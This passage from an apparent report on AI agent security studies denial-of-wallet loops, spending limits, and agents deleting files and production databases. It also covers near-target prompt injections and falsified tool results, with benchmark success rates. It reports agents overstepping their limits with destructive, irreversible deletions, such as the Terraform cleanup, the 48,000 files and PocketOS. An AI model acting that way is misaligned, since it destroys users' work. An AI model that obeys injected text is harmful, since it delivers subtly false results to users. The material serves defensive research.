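The figure of 14,293 is so large partly because each session began with a user prompt of only 2 to 10 tokens, which made the first call very small. Under the formula, 20 calls use 115 times the input of the first call when the starting prompt is 2,000 tokens, and 1,920 times when it is 100 tokens, although the total falls from 230,000 tokens to 192,000. Ordinary sessions also had high ratios, with medians between 24 and 55 in five of the six model families.

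Other studies counted different text and used different baselines. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted only the model's output and compared it with the output for the same queries when the tool was not malicious. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) counted input and output together, on the same coding problems with and without malicious tools. *Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) tested a malicious skill for OpenClaw, an agent program that users extend by installing sets of instructions called skills. It compared the total input when the skill was used with that of ordinary requests.

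| Study | Tokens counted | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Input over the session | Input of the same session's first call | Up to 14,293 times |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output | Same queries with an honest tool | Up to 658 times |
| Lee and colleagues | Input and output | Same problems with ordinary tools only | Up to 142.4 times |
| Dong and Lu | Input over the session | Median ordinary request | Medians of 2.74 to 16.40 times |

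These ratios can't be ranked against each other or converted into money without more information. Output usually costs more than input, and at the Mistral prices above it costs four times as much as new input and 40 times as much as cached input. The agents also differed. Zhou and colleagues used a simulator in which each query needed one tool, whereas Dong and Lu used a full installation, which includes the instructions for every enabled skill in every prompt. An ordinary request there already uses many tokens, so the same number of extra tokens produces a smaller ratio.

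A ratio can mislead even within a single study. The 658-fold increase came from Mistral Large, which wrote 57,255 tokens per query instead of 87. Seed-32B wrote more, 85,037 tokens in a different set of queries, but its ratio was only 66 because it normally wrote 1,298. For an operator, the most useful figure is the extra money the same task costs, with the price list and cache discount stated.

The studies also differ on whether the agent still completes the user's task. Zhou and colleagues looked for attacks that left the final answer correct, and usually found them. With Llama-3.3-70B, 96.2% of attacked queries in one test set produced both the extra text and a correct result, compared with a normal success rate of 98.1%. A user who checked only the answers would notice little, but the attack roughly halved the speed of another job on the same hardware, which the operator of a shared server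 might notice.

The loops that Lee and colleagues studied often did more visible damage. On science questions, most models used far more tokens with little change in accuracy, but on programming problems, three models fell below 10% accuracy. Some runs with a coding agent never ended on their own and used up their computing budget without producing any output. A denial-of-wallet attack can therefore also prevent an agent from finishing its task.

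Lee and colleagues also tried shortening a model's reasoning at each step, but this did not prevent the loops. One model still used 15 times its normal number of tokens, because the increase came mainly from extra tool calls.

### Loops that nobody planned

Agents also run up large bills without an attacker. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026, found in the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. The most expensive cost one user about $2,150. In another, a user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the step that shortens the agent's history to keep prompts small.

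The full catalogue has 110 entries, 47 of which are feature requests, acknowledged gaps or borderline cases. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries. Others involve large images inserted into prompts as text, or several sub-agents spending at once. In one case, a component that monitored the agent sent up to two million tokens to a model in a single call. Two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately, so the size of each group is approximate.

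Khan chose the projects partly because they had reports of this kind, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how common they are. A second search found relevant reports in 12 of 20 popular projects chosen without regard to cost problems. Developers often fixed a fault within days of a report, but at least one user had already paid for the overrun.

Developers can also find such faults by searching code before they cost anything. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a program that searches for loops that can repeat model or tool calls without an effective limit. It found 74 possible faults in 6,549 public agent projects, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. One confirmed fault was in an assistant published by NVIDIA. When the model's reply was empty, the code added a message asking for a real answer and called the model again,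 with no cap on the number of attempts.

Many of these projects used frameworks that already offered a step limit, but developers had left it out, switched it off or put it in the wrong place. For example, a limit on a sub-agent does not cover an outer loop that keeps restarting it. Hou and colleagues confirmed the faults by reading the code, so they did not measure how often the loops occur in use. But an outsider who can influence what a tool returns may be able to trigger a loop that would otherwise be rare. A limit that covers the whole loop helps whether or not an attacker triggered it, so nobody has to establish that first.

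### Counting calls, tokens or money

A limit on the number of calls is easy to add but controls cost poorly, because one call can cost a fraction of a cent and another several dollars. Khan gave several agent frameworks a retry loop and a budget of about half a cent. With limits on steps alone, spending reached as much as 1,395% of the budget. A few calls were enough to exceed such a small budget, but step limits can also allow overspending on larger ones.

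Tools that track money do better, but many add up the cost only after each call returns, so they allow one call too many. The check described earlier, s + c ≤ B, instead reserves the most that the next call could cost. In Khan's test with a 2-cent budget, this kind of check prevented overspending in all 30 runs, while each of the five alternatives, which counted steps or checked the cost afterwards, overspent in all 30.

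Reserving the maximum can also block calls that the agent could afford. Khan's default estimate set aside four to six times what calls actually cost. The harness returns the unused part after each call, but near the end of a budget, too little may remain to reserve for the next one. Asking for an exact token count first makes the estimate much tighter but adds one to two seconds to each call.

The maximum cost is uncertain for some reasoning models because their providers bill for hidden reasoning, which the usual cap on reply length may not include. For these models, Khan recommends the provider's controls on reasoning as the main limit and the harness's budget as a second layer.

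Sub-agents that share a budget can also overspend it. If two of them check the balance when one dollar is left, both can spend that dollar. Khan reproduced this fault with a simple shared counter, which overspent in all 30 runs. A counter that let only one sub-agent check and reserve money at a time never overspent. Khan's solution uses the programming language Rust to reject code that spends the same budget twice, but a correctly written counter in another language gives the same protection.

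Such limits restrict the damage but don't identify the attack. Zhou and colleagues found that their attack usually still worked under caps on tokens and tool calls, although the caps limited its cost. Monitors for unsafe content flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs, because nothing in the text was offensive or obviously off topic.

### Four limits tested together

Zhang and colleagues combined four limits in the harness, which checks them before it sends tool results back to the model. They tested a strict, a middle and a relaxed setting. The middle one was:

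| Limit | Middle setting |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 tokens in one step and 50,000 in a session |
| Growth per step | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first prompt if the growth also exceeds 2,000 tokens |
| Number of calls | Five tool-calling steps in a row, three calls in one step and 15 calls in total |
| Total spending | $0.10 in a session |

The limit on growth reacts early to a sudden large result. The other three stop runs whose cost builds up more gradually or comes mostly from the model's output.

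The researchers tested the limits by replaying records of 41 attacks that had lasted several turns, and all three settings stopped every one. This is good evidence that the limits work on known attacks, but a recording can't respond to a defence as a live attacker might. So the researchers also wrote seven sequences with knowledge of the limits, and the full set of limits stopped each one after it had spent at most $0.105. Of 25 live attack sessions, the limits stopped 23 before the next model call, and a provider's own limit on message size stopped the other two.

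The user still pays for the steps an attack takes before it is stopped. The limit on growth did the most to reduce this cost. Without it, the other limits stopped five of six sample attacks two to four turns later, after 4 to 15 times as much spending. A much simpler defence, a single ceiling of 20,000 tokens on the prompt, also stopped all six. It let through 26.1% of the attacks' recorded cost on average, compared with 5.1% for a slightly adjusted version of the growth limit. The simple ceiling would still be a large improvement for a developer who has no limits.

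The growth limit raised 2 false alarms in 1,050 ordinary runs. Both came from runs with a very small first prompt, which makes normal growth look large. However, this false-alarm count covers only one of the four limits, and the runs were short, averaging about three turns.

Longer tasks were much harder to accommodate. In a test of 60 ordinary tasks of 8 to 12 steps, the middle setting's limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted every task at the sixth turn. The researchers then made that limit depend on how fast the history was growing. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 tasks, and the full set still stopped all 41 recorded attacks, but the fixed spending limit became the main obstacle to legitimate work, cutting off seven of the tasks.

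### Budgets that depend on progress

A fixed budget has to cover the longest legitimate task, so an attacker can waste up to that amount. Zhang and colleagues tried releasing the budget in stages. An agent started with a limit of $0.10. The harness raised the limit to $0.13 after verifying seven of the task's ten milestones and to $0.16 after verifying all ten, without counting progress reported by the model or its tools.

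They compared this with a fixed limit of $0.10 on 24 tasks, using Mistral Small 4 and switching off the other three limits:

| | Fixed limit | Limit that rises with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Tasks the limit cut off | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average cost per task | $0.099 | $0.113 |

Agents completed more tasks under the rising limit, but they were also allowed to spend more. The trial did not test a fixed limit of $0.16, which might have let them complete just as many. Checking progress would help in attacked runs, where an agent that achieved nothing could waste only about $0.10 instead of $0.16. The trial did not include attacks, so it did not measure that benefit.

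Caching probably affected the result as well. Under the fixed limit, the agent completed 4 of 12 tasks when that run came first and 9 of 12 when it came second. The provider might have cached some of the text by the second run, so the same 10 cents probably bought more work. Under the rising limit, the agent completed 11 of 12 tasks in either order.

In the interview task, the harness could release more money each time the summary gained an entry for another candidate, and none when the agent reread a file. As with the watchdog, the harness would need to check more than whether an entry exists, so this method works best when ordinary code can verify each stage.

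Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, tested a related design on simulated customer service tasks. People or software divide the task into subtasks in advance, and the harness confirms that each one is complete by checking the application's own records, such as an order database. Each subtask gets a budget only once, so the agent cannot earn more by failing and starting again. The budget is

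B = (1 + ε) · max(Y, q),

where Y is an estimate of the tokens the subtask needs, based on the more demanding ordinary runs, q is the most that its first model call could use, and ε is a safety margin. This ties the limit to the actual needs of the work.

When a subtask runs out of tokens or seems stuck, the harness pauses it and may let it resume from the last verified state. The extra tokens come from a reserve that all subtasks share and nobody can refill during the run. Without this limit, an attacker could repeatedly interrupt subtasks and get the agent a new token budget each time.

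On ordinary tasks, agents with these budgets completed about as many as agents without them and used about the same number of tokens. Under attack, the savings depended on where the extra cost came from. The table shows the strongest version of each attack, using Qwen3.8-Flash:

| Source of extra cost | Tokens without budgets | Tokens with budgets | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% |
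| Repeated additions to the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% |
| False error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% |

The saving in the last row is small partly because the false errors made an unprotected agent use only about a fifth more tokens than it did with no attack.

Across all strengths of attack, agents with budgets but no reserve for recovery completed 21% to 31% of their tasks, while those with the reserve completed 55% to 64%. Without any means of recovery, a spending limit can therefore let an attack meant to waste the user's money prevent the work from being finished. This fits the earlier argument that a limit cannot finish a task. Under the strongest attack on the history, the agent completed 43% of its tasks even with the reserve, compared with 57% when it had no budget and spent more.

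Chen and colleagues' design suits routine work in which the stages are known and a database shows when each is complete. It would be harder to use for open-ended research or for writing, where a program can't easily tell whether a subtask has succeeded.

### Keeping, deleting or compressing the history

Limits stop a run once it becomes expensive. A harness can also make each step cheaper by reducing T, the amount of text each result adds to later prompts. If compression cut each result in the earlier example from 1,000 tokens to 100, 40 calls would use 158,000 input tokens instead of 860,000. Compression doesn't end the loop, though, and the total would still grow faster than the number of calls.

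Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling earlier tool results. The harness kept them in full, deleted them and left a marker, or replaced them with short lists of facts. Ordinary code wrote the lists without another model call. The researchers planned 144 sessions on two providers. Half used tasks whose tool results repeated the necessary facts and added useless text. The other half used tasks in which each result contained a different fact that the agent would need later.

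In the first group, keeping the full history cost 21.2% to 35.9% more than deleting or compressing it. But deletion is a poor general solution, because in the second group the agent completed only 2 of 12 tasks on each provider when the harness deleted earlier results. With compression, it completed 10 of 12 on one provider and 11 of 12 on the other, about as many as with the full history.

The savings were only around a hundredth of a cent per session because the sessions were short and the models cheap. The formula suggests that longer sessions would save a larger share. The more serious limitation is that code must recognize the important facts. It can extract an order number or a date from a structured result, but an interviewer's comments are free text, and the sentence that matters may be anywhere in them. A model could summarize the comments, but that would require another call, and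 the same injection might affect the summary.

A sensible compromise would be to give the model the short version and keep the full result in a file outside the prompt. The agent could open the file if it needed a detail, and the user would pay for the full text only then.

### Who should set the limits

Few tool developers seem to provide limits themselves. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public code repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. They looked for signs of the four kinds of limit. Only 71 (1.9%) had any. Of these, 67 had one kind, four had two or three, and none had all four. The scan relied on patterns in the code, but manual checks of 60 repositories supported its classifications.

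The scanned repositories contain tools and the software that connects them, whereas Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness should enforce spending limits. The result therefore does not mean that 98% of agents have no limit. A tool has no access to the cost of the rest of the session, and a malicious tool would not apply a limit to itself. The scan does show that a developer who connects an agent to a public tool should not expect the tool to limit spending.

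The provider has the most reliable record of use and can cap a whole account, which protects the customer even if the harness is faulty. But an account cap may be far too high for a single task, and reaching it stops every agent on the account. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend limits at several levels. A company sets a budget for each application, a developer defines what counts as progress on a task, and a user can choose a lower limit for one request. The tightest limit applies, and nobody can raise a limit set at a higher level.

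## Deleting and overwriting files the task may touch

A spending limit does not protect files, because a tool call that costs a fraction of a cent can erase months of work. The task itself may require the same kind of call. An agent that can edit a file can usually empty it too, so an injection can make the agent destroy the file without any extra permission.

### What permission to write includes

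Write access includes creating a file, appending text to it, replacing its contents and deleting it. Software often combines these operations. Many file-writing tools take a path and some text, then create the file if it doesn't exist or replace its contents if it does. On Unix-like systems, a program with write permission on a file can add a line or erase all the text, but permission to delete the file depends on the folder's permissions.

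The interview task needs only some of these operations:

| Operation | Does the task need it? | What an injection could still do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Yes, if there is no summary yet | Produce an empty or false summary |
| Append | Only if the agent adds candidates one at a time | Add text that contradicts earlier entries |
| Replace | Only to correct a draft | Put rubbish in place of a good draft |
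| Delete | No | Remove the summary |

A policy for this task can block deletion without hindering the task. But that achieves little if the agent may still overwrite the file, because it can replace the contents with nothing. Encrypting a file also makes it useless without deleting it. Hu and colleagues list encryption among harmful tool behaviors, alongside deleting the files in which an agent keeps its memory, its reference documents and its user's credentials.

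A stateful policy can do better by letting the agent create interview_summary.md only if no file of that name exists, and afterwards replace only files it created during the same run. The agent could then correct its own draft but not overwrite last month's summary. An injection could still ruin the draft, but the user would lose only that run's work.

This rule does not suit tasks that change existing work. An agent that fixes a bug has to replace code that somebody else wrote, and that code can often be anywhere in a directory. Some tasks also require deletion, so the agent can't finish them if deletion is banned. For such work, the user needs a way to restore the old contents.

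### An attack, an accident and a false alarm

Three widely reported cases show what an agent's existing access can destroy, but they had different causes.

In July 2025, a hacker attacked Amazon's coding assistant Q. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that the hacker had added instructions to wipe users' computers, and that Amazon had then included them in a public release. The instructions also covered cloud resources, according to SC Media.

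Amazon Web Services' *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) gives the most direct account of the damage. An access token in the build system had broader permissions than it needed. The attacker used it to add code to the extension's public repository, and an automatic process put that code into version 1.84.0. A syntax error stopped the code from running, so it changed no customer's files. The attacker claimed to have made the wiper defective on purpose, as a warning.

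The hostile text in this case came with the product, whereas an injection usually sits in a web page or file that the agent reads later. The wiping would still have relied on access that users had already given their assistant. A policy confining the agent to one project's files would have limited the damage to that project.

The loss of about 48,000 files in September 2026 was an accident. The account comes from the developer's Reddit post. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes the post as since deleted, and the account had not been independently confirmed when Antipov (2026) reported it in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*.

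InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that a developer asked Claude Code to copy some files, test fixes on the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. For the last, the agent had to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called a mirror. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new script that deleted the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions (Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk), and the script followed them into the live project.

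The script ran for 103 seconds and logged 55,550 deleted files. According to Antipov, 7,332 of them belonged to the old mirror, and the developer attributed the other 48,218 to the live project. A rule that allowed deletion only inside the mirror would not have prevented the loss unless the monitor had followed every link to its real location before deciding whether to allow the deletion.

The project used Git, a program that records earlier versions of files, but Git kept its history in a folder inside the project, and the script damaged that folder too. InternetUA reports that Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents. The developer had no current copy on another machine. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable. Reddit users suggested file-recovery software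 and Windows shadow copies, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether either helped.

The television edit reportedly lost in October 2026 was probably not an AI incident. Unnamed sources told the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* that a production company had given an agent access to its server and the agent had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Örn (2026) summarized that first report in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* and put the loss at many hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown but knew of no AI involvement.

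Priestley (2026) reported five days later, in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, that TV4 had investigated and found human error with no AI involved. The backup of the edit had failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, but the premiere moved from November 2026 to 2027. TV4 had an interest in the outcome, but its investigation is better evidence than the unnamed sources.

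### What experiments can add

None of these cases shows how often an injection would make an agent destroy a file. Two experiments described earlier give a better idea. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, models were more suspicious of attacks that destroyed data. In Joos and Pradel's tests, a model acting as judge stopped most attacks, which included deleting a system file and overwriting credentials.

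The success rates in these studies combine several kinds of harm, so they do not measure the risk to a file that the task may change. That risk could be higher or lower than the combined rates. Few legitimate tasks require deleting a system file, so a model has a good reason to object. But when the user has asked the agent to write to interview_summary.md, only the new text distinguishes a correction from sabotage.

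Hu and colleagues studied a different route, in which a malicious tool deletes files through its own code. They built 100 examples of each harmful behavior on their list and hid similar code in thousands of real tools. The scanners they tested missed many of the malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones. These results show that scanning a tool before installation is not enough to protect files, especially since a tool usually has the same file access as the agent that runs it. They do not show how readily an agent would follow an injected instruction to delete something, because the study measured detection.

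### Working on a copy

An agent can change files most safely in a copy. The harness duplicates the files, the agent works on the duplicates, and a person or program compares them with the originals before merging anything. If the agent deletes or ruins files in the copy, the user can discard it.

Cloud services offer something similar for infrastructure. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes how the hosting company Railway collects proposed changes to a project and applies them only when the user deploys them. The user can first inspect the differences and drop individual changes.

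The copy has to be separate from the originals. The developer who lost 48,000 files had asked for a copy, but links inside it led back to the originals. It is safer to run the agent in an environment where the originals are read-only or absent. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files commands can reach, but Antipov points out that it does not work on Windows without an added Linux environment.

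Separation requires storage and some setup, but the savings from skipping it can be small. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, alexeyondata recounts putting a new website on the same infrastructure as an existing course platform to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month. Claude Code had advised against this, and it later destroyed the course platform's infrastructure while cleaning up after the new site.

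Review is usually the larger part of the work. A reviewer can spot mass deletion in seconds because a list of differences shows the missing files. Reading changes to 200 files takes much longer, and the reviewer may miss a plausible error in one of them.

### Versions and snapshots

Versioned storage keeps the old contents whenever somebody changes or deletes a file. A snapshot records a whole disk or database at one moment. Either can restore work an agent has destroyed, provided the agent cannot also destroy the stored copies.

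The course platform shows how easily that condition fails. Its owner managed it with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and keeps a record of the ones it controls. In February 2026, working on a new computer that lacked this record, the agent created duplicates of existing resources. During the cleanup, it loaded the old record and told Terraform to destroy everything in it. This deleted the database, which held two and a half years of student work, and all the snapshots the owner could see.

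AWS found another snapshot that the customer could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table in the recovered database had 1,943,200 rows. The owner had bought faster support during the emergency, which added about 10% to the cloud bill. The recovery was lucky, because a customer cannot plan around a copy that only the provider knows about.

In July 2026, another customer complained in the forum thread *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* (denseflux, 2026) that Railway's own agent had wiped a production database. The company's support bot replied that Railway could not restore data after actions by the user, including those the agent took on the user's behalf. The customer had no backups and disputed the bot's statement that the cheaper plan included them.

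Snapshots therefore need credentials that the agent never holds. The owner of the course platform now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, with versioning switched on. Every night, an automatic job restores the latest backup to a new database, runs a simple query on it and then stops the database. The restoration takes 20 to 30 minutes, and a stopped database costs only its storage. A test like this might have exposed the failing backup at TV4 before anybody needed it. It would not reveal false data, because a query that counts rows can succeed on a table full of wrong answers.

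#### How long a clean copy lasts

If nobody notices the damage in time, the backups will contain it too. Let I be the time between backups and R the time the provider keeps each one. When the damage occurs, the newest clean backup may already be almost I old. If somebody notices after a delay d, that backup may be d + I old. It is certain to exist only if

d + I < R, or d < R − I.

Railway's *Backups* lists three schedules, which give these limits:

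| Schedule | Kept for | Most work missing from the newest clean backup | Time within which somebody must notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 days | 1 day | 5 days |
| Weekly | 27 days | 7 days | 20 days |
| Monthly | 89 days | 30 days | 59 days |

Suppose an agent overwrites an interview summary and nobody opens the file for six weeks. By then, only the monthly schedule is certain to have a backup from before the damage. If the agent wrote the good summary after that backup, the monthly schedule won't have it either. Running all three schedules provides recent copies when damage is found quickly and older ones when it is found late.

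Restoring a whole snapshot also discards every good change made since it was taken. In the course platform's case, the newest nightly backup was about 21 hours old when the agent destroyed the database, so it lacked anything students had submitted that day. When the damage affects only part of the data, it is usually better to restore the snapshot to a separate place and copy back only the damaged items. That takes longer, and somebody has to work out which items the agent damaged.

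Versioning avoids part of this problem because it can restore a single file to its state just before the bad change. Every old version takes up storage. Versioning also keeps information that people may want to erase for good, such as an interviewer's remarks about a rejected candidate, so somebody must still be able to remove old versions. That person should not have to give the agent the same permission.

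### Delayed deletion

Under delayed deletion, a delete command hides the data immediately but removes it only after a waiting period, during which the user can reverse the command.

An accident in April 2026 showed that the delay has to cover every method of deletion. An agent working for PocketOS, whose software serves car-rental businesses, deleted the company's production database at Railway to try to fix an unrelated problem. Railway's website already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the programming interface the agent used carried them out immediately. Abdelwahab explains that the same command also made the backups look unavailable.

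Railway recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and also delays the deletion of backups.

The permissions were also too broad. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that covered the whole account, although Railway offers tokens limited to a single project or environment. A narrower token might have blocked the call. But an agent whose task includes managing that database's storage could still need permission to delete, and then the delay would be the better protection.

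A delay of 48 hours is short. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the data is gone by 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. Alerting a person immediately makes the delay much more useful. The delay also means that the provider has to store the data for two more days and that users have to wait to remove anything sensitive.

Delayed deletion works only at the level where the provider applies it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another thread on Railway's forum, a customer had erased data with a command inside the database and asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS got. A reply said the two situations were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole storage volume and Railway has safeguards for that. A command inside the database leaves the volume in place, so a delay on deleting volumes does not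 apply. Delayed deletion also does not apply when an agent replaces a file's contents, because the file still exists in the storage system.

### Confirmation before an irreversible step

Tiffany and colleagues suggest requiring a person to confirm high-stakes actions. This can prevent a loss but cannot reverse one, so its value depends on whether the person understands what they are approving.

The owner of the course platform had a chance to stop the destruction. The agent said it would use Terraform to remove the duplicates because Terraform had created them. That sounded logical, and the owner let it continue. A more useful warning would have listed the resources the command was about to remove, including the production database. Similarly, few people would approve a cleanup if they knew that 48,218 of the 55,550 files were outside the folder they wanted to clean.

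The harness or the service should produce that list, because if the agent describes its own action, an injection can influence the description too. The list should give each file's real location and mark any file that has no recent backup.

The owner now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands by hand. This is the strictest form of confirmation, and it loses much of the time the agent saved. Deletion protection takes less time. It is a setting that makes a service reject deletion until somebody switches it off. The extra step prevents many accidents, but it stops a hijacked agent only if the agent lacks permission to change the setting. The owner acknowledges that a command can remove the protection.

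### Undoing a whole run

These protections mostly work on one file, disk or command at a time. An agent may change several files that have to agree, such as a summary and an index that lists it. Restoring only one leaves them inconsistent.

Databases avoid this with transactions, which are all-or-nothing groups of changes. A harness could treat a whole run this way by taking a snapshot before the run, keeping the changes separate until the run passes its checks, and discarding them all if it fails. *ElephantAgent* restores an agent's own state in a similar way. User files are harder to restore because other people may edit them during the run. If a colleague corrects the summary after the agent has damaged it, restoring the earlier snapshot also erases the correction.

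A transaction also covers only what the harness controls. It cannot recall an email that somebody has read, and a payment may be irreversible once the bank has processed it. The best available remedy is then a compensating action, such as emailing a correction or requesting a refund, but this can fail and often depends on somebody else's cooperation.

Developers can reduce this problem by having the harness check the agent's summary before anyone emails it to the hiring manager. An error found during the check then affects only a file. The delay matters when the email is urgent, and some tasks require sending a message early because the next step depends on the reply.

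Restoring a file, even perfectly, may come too late to prevent a bad decision. If a manager has already rejected a candidate because of a ruined summary, the earlier version shows that the decision was wrong, but somebody still has to contact the candidate and reopen the application.

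## Work that is finished but wrong

Users restore an earlier version of a file only after they notice that the current one is wrong. The error may go unnoticed if the agent finishes on time, stays within budget and delivers a file that looks right. The interview summary with a false "strong hire" is an example, and an attacker can cause this kind of failure in two ways.

An attacker can get an agent to report a false verdict either by planting an instruction to misreport an accurate feedback file, or by changing the data in the file so that the agent accurately copies a verdict that is false.

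Injected instructions and false data call for different remedies. If the attacker has only added an instruction to a file, the right answer is still there, and an agent that ignored the instruction would find it. If the data is false, the agent needs evidence from another source, because resisting injection doesn't correct the data.

### Text that sways a decision without giving an order

Hostile text can change an agent's decision without giving a command or stating a false fact about the matter being decided. This violates judgment integrity, the requirement that irrelevant text should not change a decision. Besides the paper that contains praise of itself, Qu and colleagues give the example of product reviews that lead a shopping agent to misjudge quality. An agent that never mistook data for a command could still make this error, because it has to read the reviews to choose a product.

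Judgment integrity is hard to enforce. A harness can keep untrusted text from influencing the choice of tool, or trace where a tool call's arguments came from, but it can't keep a paper away from the agent that has to judge it. Qu and colleagues examined 11 defence systems and found none that guaranteed judgment integrity. Five offered partial protection, mostly by detecting or removing suspicious text, and six offered none.

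They anticipate the objection that the idea is too vague to be useful, and answer that naming the gap is worthwhile even if nobody can yet close it. The definition depends on somebody knowing which text is irrelevant, but in a test, the tester writes the added text and knows the right answer. Unlike a monitor, the tester can also run the same task with and without the added text and count how often the decision changes.

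### Injections that seek a nearly right answer

*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports paired tests like this with planted instructions. It focuses on near-target injections, which are meant to produce a result that resembles the right one but contains a false or harmful change. Suppose a user wants an announcement for a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. In a typical older test, the planted instruction would be to drop the announcement and print an unrelated word. In a near-target injection, it would be to write a normal announcement but give the time as 11 a.m. A model could pass the older test by rejecting anything off topic and still get the time wrong.

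Their benchmark, NTBench, has 1,399 language tasks from ten datasets, including question answering, summarization and code completion. It also uses the agent tasks in AgentDojo and in AgentDyn, a newer suite in which the agent must plan as it discovers information. For comparison, the researchers used fixed-target attacks, whose goals come from existing test suites. An attempt counted as a success only if the model made the specific change the attacker wanted with the injection and did not make it without the injection.

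Each case allowed three attempts, using three different injections that the researchers had prepared in advance and used on every model. The case counted as a success for the attacker if at least one attempt worked. These are the results, in percent:

| Model | Language tasks, fixed target | Language tasks, false answer | AgentDojo, false result | AgentDyn, false result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2 | 36.7 | 21.5 | 31.6 |
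| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 | 33.0 | 32.4 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 | 9.6 | 10.9 | 16.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 | 19.2 | 7.5 | 16.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 | 35.7 | 27.6 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5 | 51.3 | 32.2 | 43.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 36.2 | 16.4 | 35.3 |

On language tasks, injections seeking a false answer succeeded 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points more often than fixed-target attacks. The result for Meta-SecAlign-70B is the most striking because its developers trained it specifically to resist injection. On the agent tasks, fixed-target attacks succeeded in at most 6.3% of cases against any model.

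The rates would be lower for an attacker with only one chance. A single injection seeking a false answer worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B 17.8% of the time. If every task were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, three attempts would succeed at least once in

1 − (1 − 0.178)³ ≈ 44.5%

of cases. The actual figure was 36.7%, so the successes were concentrated in tasks that were easier to corrupt. Even so, one attempt at a false answer succeeded more often than three fixed-target attempts did, for every model.

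The false results on agent tasks could differ only slightly from the correct ones. In one banking task, the user wants to schedule a recurring payment of 50 for 1 April, and the false versions change the amount to 51 or the date to 2 April. A rule that compared the new payment with the user's earlier ones might catch the wrong amount, but many policies would allow either version.

The higher success rates of near-target attacks may come partly from injections that suited the task better. Gong and colleagues wrote these injections for each task, starting from a correct answer, whereas the fixed-target attacks on language tasks came from a general collection. A real attacker may not know the correct answer. The tests of success also differed on agent tasks, where a near-target attack usually had to produce a call with the right tool and key values, while a fixed-target attack had to leave the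 simulated accounts in a certain state. The models ran with little or no reasoning and, on the agent tasks, without any added defence.

Three experts also checked a sample of the supposedly false targets. They agreed that 91.3% of the targets for language tasks and 98.0% of those for agent tasks were wrong, so a few of the targets counted as errors were acceptable answers. Even so, a low attack success rate on fixed targets is poor evidence that an agent's results will be correct.

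NTBench separately measured harmful changes, such as an accurate announcement that also reveals the organizer's private phone number. Every model made harmful changes less often than it gave false answers. Claude Opus 5 made the harmful change in 4.1% of language tasks, the lowest rate of the seven models, but gave a false answer in 19.2%. The gap may exist because a harmful request gives a model a reason to refuse, whereas a new starting time looks like an ordinary correction.

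Training may narrow the gap. *LocalAlign* (2026) describes training a model on near-target examples and giving the most weight to those closest to the right answer. Gong and colleagues say this improves resistance beyond fixed targets, but they did not include a model trained this way in NTBench.

### False data used in good faith

Training a model to ignore an attacker's instructions doesn't help when the attacker gives none. Tao and Yin (2026) studied this case in *When Tools Silently Lie*, using a benchmark called ToxicBench. An agent answers questions about data tables, and a program between the agent and its tools changes the result of a successful call without changing the table. In one task, the user asks which store had the highest revenue. The table shows that it was Store B, with $450,000, but the result the agent receives attributes that amount to Store A. The agent gets no error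 message, and the amount is plausible.

Tao and Yin ran 118 tasks with a GPT model in three agent frameworks. Altering a result lowered the share of correct answers from 99% to 67% in LangGraph, from 98% to 59% in smolagents and from 92% to 66% in AutoGen. The altered result reached the agent in only 74% to 86% of runs, so these drops understate the effect on an agent that receives it. When the altered result did reach the agent, the agent adopted the false conclusion without any check 27% to 53% of the time, depending on the framework.

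The agents could easily have checked, because most of the tables had fewer than a dozen rows and the correct data was still there. But if a tool attaches the correct number to the wrong group, the agent has to go back to the rows and see which group the number belongs to in order to catch the error, because the number itself will seem reasonable.

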